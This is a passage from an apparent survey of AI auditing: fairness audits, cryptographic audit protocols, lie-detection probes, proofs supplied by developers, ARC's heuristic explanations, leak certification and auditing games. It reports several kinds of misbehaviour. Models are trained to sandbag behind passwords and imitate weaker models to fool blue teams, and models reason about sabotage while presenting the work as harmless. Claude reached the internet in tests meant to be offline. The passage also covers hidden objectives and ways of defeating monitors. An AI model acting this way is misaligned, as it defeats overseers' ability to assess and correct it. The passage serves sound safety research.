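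The result also holds for families that can fit any decisions with a limited number of errors. For families in between, Godinot and colleagues ran experiments on popular models for tabular data and found that the better a family could fit random labels, the more room a developer had to change the gap after an audit. Clever query selection is also difficult in practice. The best-known efficient method has to train many copies of the model, and Yan and Zhang proved that even estimating how many queries the best strategy would save is computationally hard. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than outside access.

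### When the developer updates the model

Developers also replace models for ordinary reasons, and an audit can take months. Requiring the new model to give the same answer as the old one to every audit query can be too strict. If the auditor used enough queries to identify the old model, a replacement that agrees on all of them will be almost the same model.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a looser rule, under which only the parity gap has to stay the same. The developer supplies a random sample of the old model's decisions and names the family that the new model will come from. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one model in that family with the same gap as the old model, and in a strong audit, the auditor finds all of them.

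If the new family is finite, the number of samples needed for a weak audit grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from a thousand candidate models to a million roughly doubles the number. For infinite families, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, which measures how many different patterns of decisions the family can produce across the two groups. A weak audit is possible exactly when this dimension is finite, and the number of samples needed is roughly the dimension divided by ε².

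A finite dimension is a weak requirement, because every network with a fixed number of weights meets it. For a large network, the dimension, and with it the number of samples, may still be enormous. The new measure is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many examples are needed to learn a model from a given family, but it is smaller by at most a constant factor in the cases Ajarra and Basu compare.

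They tested the method on two small datasets, replacing a logistic regression model with either a small neural network or a random forest (many decision trees combined). With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, and 0.008 on the student performance dataset. Both errors exceed the tolerance of 0.005 that Ajarra and Basu set for replacement models. They also drew a limited number of candidate models from each family instead of searching the whole family.

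Two models can have the same parity gap and disagree about almost every individual, so a weak audit of the gap certifies very little else about a model. A replacement model could have the same gap but a new backdoor. An assessor who cares about several properties has to check separately that the new model preserves each one.

### Checking every subgroup

A model can treat large groups equally and still discriminate against smaller groups within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that approves only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the model approves half of each group (men, women, black people and white people) but refuses every black woman and every white man.

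The obvious remedy is to check every combination of protected attributes. With 30 attributes, there are 2^30 subgroups, or about a billion. Checking them all doesn't require many more queries, because the auditor can reuse the same sample for every subgroup, and the sample only has to grow in proportion to the number of attributes. The difficulty is the computing needed to find the worst subgroup in that sample.

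Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a general learning problem. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and one subgroup makes up a fraction α of the population and has an approval rate of ½ + β. The rule "approve members of the subgroup and refuse everyone else" then predicts the model's decision correctly with probability ½ + 2αβ. For a subgroup that is 10% of the population with a 70% approval rate, the rule is right 54% of the time.

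So every subgroup that the model treats unusually well gives a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance, and every such rule points to unequal treatment. Finding a rule of a given type that predicts better than chance, whenever one exists, is called weak agnostic learning. It is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple types of rule such as combinations of attributes joined by "and".

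The equivalence is also useful in practice, because standard learning methods often succeed on real data despite the worst-case result. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search a dataset about crime in American communities for unfairly treated subgroups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes. They found that standard training methods can produce violations like the one in the example, and that their search worked well enough to train models that largely avoided such violations. A subgroup found this way is a witness that anyone can check on fresh data.

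The auditor also has to restrict which subgroups count. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misjudges, so the auditor can't require equal treatment for every possible set. The small sample is also enough to test only subgroups of reasonable size. Inputs that contain a rare trigger, for example, form a subgroup that probably has no members in the sample.

### Comparing groups without learning the model

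An auditor can measure a parity gap without knowing the whole model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), each query consists of one person from every group, and the developer returns only the differences between the model's decisions about them. For two groups, each answer is 1, 0 or −1. If the model approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other, the answers average 0.2, which is the parity gap, regardless of how the auditor pairs people.

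The auditor keeps a list of possible comparison rules and asks only about pairs on which the remaining rules disagree. The number of queries needed depends partly on how many rules can each differ from a common baseline on exactly one query, which is the same pattern that made the corridors hard. But an auditor who tolerates an error rate of ε can ignore rules that differ only on inputs rarer than that, so this part of the lower bound never exceeds roughly 1/ε. Fairness audits avoid the million-corridor problem this way because they measure an average, but an audit for a rare dangerous behaviour can't use the same tolerance.

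Comparisons also reveal less about the model than individual decisions do, which may make developers more willing to cooperate. Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a small set of comparison queries that would identify the exact model is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model stays confidential.

### Developers who answer auditors differently

The discussion so far has assumed that the answers are honest. But regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, and a developer who recognises the queries can give answers that ordinary users would not get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and had removed the matching advertisements.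 Fairness figures are especially easy to distort. In an audit of 400 people from two equal groups, two false answers can hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups.

If a developer falsifies only some of the answers, the auditor can repeat each query on similar inputs and take a majority vote. Ajarra and Basu calculate how many repetitions this takes. Suppose the developer falsifies each answer with probability 0.2, and a similar input has a different true answer with probability 0.05. An audit of 1,000 queries then needs 79 repetitions of each to be 95% reliable, or 79,000 queries in total. At a falsification rate of 0.4, the total rises to more than a million. The vote fails once half the answers are wrong, and a developer who can recognise an audit has no reason to keep the error rate below that level.

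An auditor can use prior knowledge to check a developer's answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects examples whose correct answers are known independently, and flags the developer if its answers contradict too many of them. The examples have to stay private, because a developer that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

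Even private examples help only when honest models are accurate. The auditor has to tolerate as many errors as an honest model would make, so a dishonest platform can falsify some answers without being detected. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with between 100 and 5,000 queries. When the model had to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the amount of unfairness that could stay hidden shrank to zero as the number of queries grew, because good models make few errors on this task. In the other three cases, which included predicting employment from census data, some unfairness could stay hidden even with 5,000 queries.

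Another defence is to keep the developer from knowing which answers the auditor will read. The protocol of Godinot and colleagues works as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The developer records the model's answers to all of them and commits to the record, so that it can't change an answer later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries someone reads from a database.
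4. The auditor computes the parity gap and also checks a few inputs whose true answers are already known, for example from querying the public version of the service.

The cryptography adds little delay. Retrieving one entry from a 128-megabyte database took about 28 milliseconds. The table shows how often the auditor would catch a developer who tries to hide half of the model's parity gap, if 50 answers are known in advance.

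| Dataset and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These percentages come from formulas applied to real datasets, not from audits of real developers. They assume a developer who wants at least an 80% chance of passing. In the calculation, hidden selection makes this developer remove the whole gap from the recorded answers instead of half of it, so the auditor is up to twice as likely to notice. The gain would be smaller against a developer who accepts a higher risk of failing. Detection is poor for the hateful posts because the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data.

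The protocol is also limited for safety audits because the developer sees every candidate input and can prepare for the whole set. A model that behaves well on all the candidates but badly on a trigger outside them passes even when every answer is true.

### What more access, data or computing is worth

In practice auditors have to negotiate for everything they get. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount this case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and measure what each kind of resource contributes to an audit.

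They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor on three tasks. In each task they varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was.

- Estimating a parity gap. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, and the probe saw between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.
- Detecting a swapped answer. A developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The models were 1,500 small classifiers.
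- Detecting lies. The probe judges whether a language model's reply is a lie. The models were four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe learned from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts.

For the second and third tasks, the score is the probability that the probe ranks a random bad response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

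| Task | More queries | More access | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap (reduction in error) | 0.04 to 0.10, for larger probes | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped answers (gain in score) | helps up to about 100 queries per model | about 0.19 in total, from a start of 0.50 | little beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies (gain in score) | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | 0.13 from the last hidden layer, at most 0.01 from each further one | at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

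As expected, seeing the model's internals adds little when measuring the parity gap, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. For swapped answers, a probe that saw only yes/no decisions never did better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries. Goyal and colleagues chose each swapped response to look plausible, and a single decision doesn't show which input produced it. The hidden layer nearest the input helped because it holds information about the input that later layers discard.

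For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. Probes with both the larger dataset and the hidden layer scored 0.98. Access mattered less for some models than others. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, though more transcripts could make up for the missing layers on Mistral. A regulator's access rule based on one of these models could easily be wrong for another.

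These results are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these tests, a harmful context pressured the model into choosing a different answer from the one it normally gives. Probes with full access and all 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral in that test, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, probably because the probes fit the training examples more closely. More of the same data therefore won't help an auditor catch an unfamiliar kind of deception, and Goyal and colleagues found that access to hidden layers didn't reliably help either.

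## Structure and proofs supplied by the developer

An auditor with full access to a model still has to find whatever is wrong with it. The developer knows the model better and usually has more computing power, so the developer could do the search and supply something that lets the auditor check the answer with little computation. The auditor can then keep the original question, such as whether the payment network ever approves an unverified account.

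### Finding a proof and checking one

When a verifier proves a network safe, it can leave a record for others to check. For each linear case that the verifier considered, the record needs only one multiplier per inequality to rule out an unsafe input. The auditor multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and gets a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. A developer could run the verifier for a month and hand over the record, which the auditor could then check without any search. But the record lists every case, so it can be exponentially long.

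Some safe networks probably have no short proof of any other kind either, because NP would equal coNP if they all did. A developer can't supply a short proof for those networks, but can design or train a different one with a proof in mind. Verification-aware training, which tightens the bounds a verifier can compute, is a mild version of this.

### Monotone networks

A developer can build some properties into the architecture. For example, if all weights on the paths from a feature to the output are nonnegative and every activation function is nondecreasing, raising the feature can't lower the score. The auditor checks the sign of each weight once, which is feasible for a network of any size, whereas checking monotonicity in an arbitrary ReLU network is coNP-complete.

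The payment network passes this check for all three features, which also makes harder questions easy to answer. Its score for an unverified account is highest when s and p are both 1, so a single run on v = 0, s = 1, p = 1 shows whether it ever approves such an account. The network does approve the account in that run. Similarly, one run with p set to 1 and the other features set to 0 shows whether an attacker who controls p can force approval.

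A monotone network can still contain the backdoor, since adding the phrase only raises the score. The auditor has to make the extra run to find it. If the network is monotone in only some features, one run doesn't cover the others.

This design suits credit and insurance models but not language, because adding a word can make a request either more or less dangerous. Even for credit, a network with only ReLU units and non-negative weights can't learn a score that levels off as income grows, so designers have to add other kinds of unit.

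### Decompositions and symmetries

Simas asks which inputs a system could lose without changing any of its decisions. In his main example, a controller has eight yes/no sensors and picks the action with the highest score:

- brake: 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)
- steer: 2(1 − x₁)x₂
- continue: 4x₁

An auditor who has only a program that computes the scores may have to try all 256 readings. With the formulas, the auditor can see that six sensors never appear in them and are safe to remove. The other two are necessary. For example, when x₁ = 0, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the action from braking to steering.

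The table applies Simas's formulas for the auditor's work to larger systems of yes/no sensors, leaving out constant factors for the tree.

| Developer supplies | Auditor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores written as sums of products, with one factor per sensor | whether the factors for removed sensors are constant | 3 products, 300 sensors: at most 900 comparisons |
| A decision rule made of small checks arranged in a tree | whether two readings agree on the kept sensors but need different actions | 1,000 sensors, two branches per node: about a million steps |
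| A proof that only the number of "yes" readings matters | one reading for each possible number | 300 sensors: about 90,000 comparisons |

The result in the last row is weaker than it seems, because if the order of the sensors is irrelevant and every combination can occur, either all the sensors matter or none do.

These figures don't include the work of discovering the structure and confirming that it describes the model. If a developer supplied formulas for the payment network that omitted unit b, p would look removable. The auditor therefore has to check that the formulas match the deployed weights, which can be as hard as the original question unless the model computes its scores directly from those formulas. A failed check may also be inconclusive, since a term that adds the same amount to every action's score fails the first check but never changes a decision.

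In Simas's largest worked case, the digit classifier, the decision tree's leaves already provide the structure, so nobody had to discover it.

### Proofs from a mechanistic account

Someone has to work out a trained transformer's structure first. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for models that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each model has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The team found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to.

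Their proofs combine a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. An auditor checks the argument once and runs the program on the model being audited. The table gives averages over 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
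| Analyse the model's three computational paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two of the paths, with crude error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof needs so much less computation because attention takes a weighted average. If no single other number in the input can make the model answer wrongly, no mixture of them can either. The program therefore only has to try inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other.

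The refinement in the fourth row addresses a common cause of loose bounds. Suppose one part of a model adds 10y to a score and another adds −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, which guarantees only that the total is at least −10. Moving both terms into one part before minimizing gives the exact bound of 0.

Gross and colleagues couldn't remove all such errors. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and its main component is about 620 times larger than the next. Yet when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst way, the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. This would be a severe problem for models with many layers.

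The auditor doesn't have to trust the account of the mechanism, because a wrong account makes the bound looser but never false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats these proofs as a way to grade explanations, with better explanations giving tighter bounds from shorter proofs.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for safety. A certified accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so a model with a planted trigger could easily pass. The method would also work with a measure of harm in place of accuracy, but the bound would have to be far tighter to rule out a rare trigger.

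### Interactive proofs

A developer can also prove a claim by answering questions that the auditor chooses at random. Suppose the developer claims the payment network approves five of its eight possible inputs. Both sides use the formula g = p + vs − vsp, which equals 1 for approved inputs and 0 for refused ones. The formula also accepts values of p, v and s other than 0 and 1.

1. The developer adds up g over all values of s and p, leaves v open, and sends the result, 2 + v. The auditor checks that its values at v = 0 and v = 1 add up to 5, then picks a random number for v, say 7. The formula gives 9.
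2. With v = 7, the developer adds up g over p and sends 1 + 7s. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The auditor picks s = 4, which gives 29.
3. The developer sends 28 − 27p. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 29. The auditor picks p = 10, which gives −242.
4. The auditor computes g(7, 4, 10) directly and also gets −242, so the claim stands.

A developer who wanted to hide the phrase might claim only two approvals and send 2v, 14s and the constant 28. These pass every sum check but fail the last step, because 28 is not −242. Two different formulas of this simple kind agree at very few points, so a false claim passes only if the auditor happens to pick one of those points. Real protocols use arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes this chance negligible.

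To prove that no unverified account gets approval, the developer would fix v = 0 and show that the count is zero. For the payment network, the count is two. The 1990 theorem IP = PSPACE guarantees an interactive proof for every true answer to a question in coNP, Sigma-2-P or #P. A safe network therefore has an interactive proof of its safety even if it has no short written one.

The auditor's work stays small, but the developer has to sum g over all inputs. For 300 binary inputs, that means 2^300 terms, which no developer can add up unless the network has some helpful structure. The practical uses involve claims that the developer can establish easily. Cryptographers have built related protocols to prove that a particular model produced a particular output, including for language models with billions of parameters. Such a proof would stop a developer from swapping answers during an audit,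 which Nayebi's zero-knowledge check can't do, but it covers only the inputs the auditor submits.

### Heuristic explanations

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates for typical cases might avoid the errors that build up in worst-case proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to develop such estimates. Its heuristic explanations are formal descriptions of a network's structure, which an algorithm uses to estimate how often the network behaves in a given way. These explanations may be as large as the network, and people don't need to understand them.

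ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. The same reasoning could expose a trigger. If a unit responds only to 40 particular bits, an algorithm that reads its weights and treats the bits as independent can calculate that the unit responds with probability 2^−40, without finding an input that contains the trigger.

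ARC conjectures that surprising regularities always have a structural explanation, and that the explanation for a network takes no more space than its weights. It tests its progress against a target called the matching sampling principle, which says that an estimator given a suitable explanation should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time. The estimator must work from structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on 100 of the 2^n inputs, the estimate may rise only to 100/2^n. The same explanation must also work for many randomly chosen questions, since otherwise it could just contain the answer.

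ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding an explanation, if one exists, may be feasible. Given a formal measure of explanation quality, a computer can search for a good explanation much as training searches for good weights. If the explanation is no larger than the network, the search should take no longer than training, and a developer could run the two side by side.

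Some explanations are larger than the rules they explain. The Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, has very short rules, but some of its regularities come from moving patterns called gliders. ARC replies that gliders matter only because the simulation is large enough for them to appear by chance, so a search about as long as the simulation would find them too. It calls this limit on the search a plausible conjecture, with no proof and no clear counterexample.

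Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the developer's computing bill would double.

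#### Results so far

In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the main result since then, a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any inputs. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the means, covariances and higher-order correlations of the units, layer by layer.

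Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU networks 256 units wide. Given the same amount of computation, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller in those with four. In networks with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

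The results for rare events matter most for safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

Random networks haven't learned anything, so they contain no backdoors or deceptive strategies. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. In 2025 ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final weights are trained. But ARC acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

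#### Obstacles

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that an algorithm can determine what needs explaining. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world, and nothing inside the model explains those facts. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he warns that an algorithm that accepts such facts as given might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" and fail to detect that the good behavior is a pretense. But an algorithm that tries to explain everything could waste computation on connections the model never made, such as the one between falling apples and the Moon's orbit.

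In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC writes that under the new plan, the algorithm should explain all of the model's computation and accept only facts about the model's data, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. This rule is clearer than the previous one, but ARC hasn't tested it on a trained language model.

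A second obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A developer who scrambled a network's weights this way could defeat any later search for an explanation. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, so an outside auditor would need access to the training process or a trustworthy record of it.

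The auditor would also have to trust the explanation. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check whether an explanation is true, because its accuracy guarantee assumes that the explaining algorithm ran correctly alongside training. This is reasonable for a developer studying its own model. But a dishonest developer could supply a false explanation and get a reassuring estimate, whereas a false explanation in one of Gross and colleagues' proofs could only weaken the bound. ARC considers a version with checkable explanations but doesn't expect it to be practical, because it would multiply the computing time by the number of parameters.

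### What a developer could leave out

All these methods move work to the developer, who must accept lower accuracy or spend more research time or computing power. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for a task that a few lines of ordinary code can perform. Developers will therefore prefer to prove whatever is easiest.

A valid proof can therefore still mislead if the developer chooses what to prove. For example, a one-line proof shows that the payment network approves every small payment from a verified account, because unit a is then 1 and the other two units can't be negative. This has no bearing on the backdoor. A developer could also prove a harder property for a range of inputs that excludes the phrase, or for a different version of the weights. To prevent this, the auditor should write the claim and choose the range of inputs before the developer starts the proof, then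 check that the proof refers to the deployed weights.

Even then, someone has to state the claim precisely. "Never approve an unverified account" is easy to formalise, but "never help to build a weapon" is not. ARC's plan would use a second AI system to recognise catastrophic outputs, and a model that could fool this detector would get a low risk estimate however good the explanation was.

One reply to these difficulties is that a developer's refusal to supply a proof is evidence that the model is unsafe. The strength of that evidence depends on how many developers of safe models could supply one. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe and that unsafe models never have a proof. If 90% of safe models come with a proof, a missing proof raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 53%. If only 5% do, the probability rises to 10.5%.

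An auditor has good reason to be suspicious of a lender that won't show its model to be monotone when its competitors routinely do. But no language model developer can currently prove the absence of dangerous outputs, so lacking a proof is not a reason to suspect any one of them. A regulator could still require a proof as a condition of use. That would be workable for credit scoring, but for language models it would currently amount to a ban.

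## What safety assessments ask, and what restricted checks can tell them

Language model developers can't yet prove their models safe, so they publish assessments. A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release, and a risk report uses such tests and other evidence to estimate an overall level of risk. Outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also publish results. One good example is enough to prove some claims in these documents, but proving others would require a search through every possible input.

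### Presence, frequency and absence

A presence claim is a claim that a model can do something or has done it. For instance, in its 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it has released. Whether a model can carry out a particular attack is a "there is" query, and one successful run is a witness that it can.

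Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder. Anthropic also writes that the model remains well below its human researchers and engineers. Taken literally, this means that no prompt, set of tools or modest amount of extra training would bring the model up to their level. Safety decisions often depend on this kind of upper limit on a model's abilities, and failed attempts cannot prove it, however many there are.

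A frequency claim gives the share of tests in which a model behaves in some way. Random sampling can estimate this share well over a defined distribution of tasks. For example, UK AISI gave models tasks whose history already contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier models. These figures cover only runs in which the sabotage continued, so they don't show how often the models commit sabotage.

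Claims about how often a behaviour occurs also depend on the person or tool that identifies it. UK AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat on its tests. It checked the monitor against known examples but still treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

An absence claim is a claim that a model never does something or lacks some property. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". To turn this into a query, someone would have to define "concerning" and then check every input, including long conversations and tasks that use tools.

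Claims that something is absent are easier to check when they cover a finite record. After Claude reached the open internet in four cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for similar cases. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

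Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the scan misses few incidents. A scan with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the known incidents may have been the easiest to notice.

Risk ratings combine all these kinds of claim with judgement. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Fable 5.1 as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. These incidents were witnesses against a broad absence claim, and a few were enough to weaken it.

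### Checking a leak and certifying that there is none

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study the claim that no prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a protected text, such as a password. This absence claim is precise enough to classify. They assume that a program called the judge can quickly recognise a leak in the model's output.

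| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check a reported leak | polynomial |
| Decide whether any prompt causes a leak | NP-complete |
| Certify that no prompt does, if outputs are deterministic | coNP-complete |
| Certify that no prompt leaks with more than a given probability, if outputs are random | harder still: a counting problem inside a "for all" |

Like the proofs for ReLU networks, these proofs encode a logical formula in a model. The model prints the secret exactly when the prompt describes an assignment that satisfies the formula.

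When outputs are random, one leak no longer refutes the claim, because it shows only that the probability of a leak is above zero. An auditor can estimate that probability for a single prompt by sampling, if it isn't too close to the limit. But there are still too many prompts to do this for all of them.

Restricting the model can make certification tractable. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for a simplified transformer in which only the last layer, which has one attention head, can attend to the whole prompt, and everything before it processes only short stretches of text. Current language models have many layers that can attend to the whole prompt, and certification is coNP-complete again with just two, even if each has only one head.

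A developer can also change the system to make the claim easy to prove. If a trusted filter runs the judge on every output and replaces any leak it detects with a harmless reply, no prompt can cause a leak that the judge would detect. The remaining risk is a disguised leak, such as one written in a code the judge can't decode.

Their experiment measured how often a limited audit misses a leak. They planted invented 16-character secrets in versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for the secrets. They tried 4,096 prompts on each of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version. In 30 of the 48, at least one prompt revealed the secret.

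An audit that tried only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would have missed every leak in 41% of these 30 cases. Most of the misses would have come from the 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts caused a leak. When only one prompt causes a leak, such an audit would miss it 94% of the time.

Feng and Stiller tested a search rule that favours prompts similar to those that have already leaked. With 256 tries, it typically found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection, but it still missed every leak in about 43% of the cases. The rule can't guide the search until it finds a first leak, so it is best at finding more examples of a problem the auditor already knows about.

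Even the complete check covers only those 4,096 prompts and one way of running the model. One combination showed no leak when the software processed prompts one at a time, but showed one when it processed them in groups of eight. A separate attack program, which could invent its own prompts, also recovered that secret.

### Verdicts that later facts can overturn

The difficulty of an audit sometimes depends on which verdict the auditor wants to certify. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) considers decisions that can be reversed as facts come to light one by one.

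In Li's example, a lender approves an applicant who has a stable income and low debt. The lender refuses if a recent default comes to light, but approves again if a guarantor then comes forward. If all four facts may eventually emerge, income and debt alone don't guarantee approval, because the default could emerge before the guarantor does. Adding the guarantor to income and debt does guarantee it, and no smaller set of facts would.

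A refusal is easier to certify than an approval. If the applicant has no guarantor, the default settles the refusal, whatever else emerges. An auditor can confirm this by checking separately that the known facts defeat each possible ground for approval. With an approval, if one ground fails, another may still support it, so the auditor may have to consider every combination of later facts.

| Task | Refusal | Approval |
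|---|---|---|
| Check that these facts settle the decision | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether some set of at most k facts settles it | NP-complete | Sigma-2-P-complete |

These results assume that someone has already written the model as a list of grounds for approval and the facts that defeat them. For some models, this list is exponentially long. Li also tested small decision trees on credit, income and medical data, and found that two to four facts were enough to settle a decision. The trees used 6 to 12 yes/no facts, so there were at most 4,096 combinations to try. This suggests that real decisions can be simpler than the worst case, but it is weak evidence about large models.

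Later evidence can also overturn a safety rating. Li's method would need a list of everything that might emerge, which nobody has for a language model.

### Searching for objectives that researchers planted

Researchers test how well auditors detect hidden objectives by training a model to have one and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. But the experiment included no models without a hidden objective, so it didn't measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

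#### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models prepared by a red team at UK AISI. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. The red team trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were decoys that performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

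A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception from a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Flagging all five would also have classified two correctly, and flagging none would have classified three correctly.

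The red team had defeated the transcript readers by training its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the decoys' odd behavior also triggered them, so the team using the probes didn't know which results to trust.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test did consistently restore its full performance. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an assessor to measure how dangerous a model's abilities are. But training on other tests didn't work, so the assessor needs a correct example of the same task the model might be sandbagging on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

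The experiment used only ten models, including five in a practice round, and one blue team, so it can't give reliable error rates. It does show that a determined adversary can cause a blue team to miss sandbaggers and raise false alarms.

#### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

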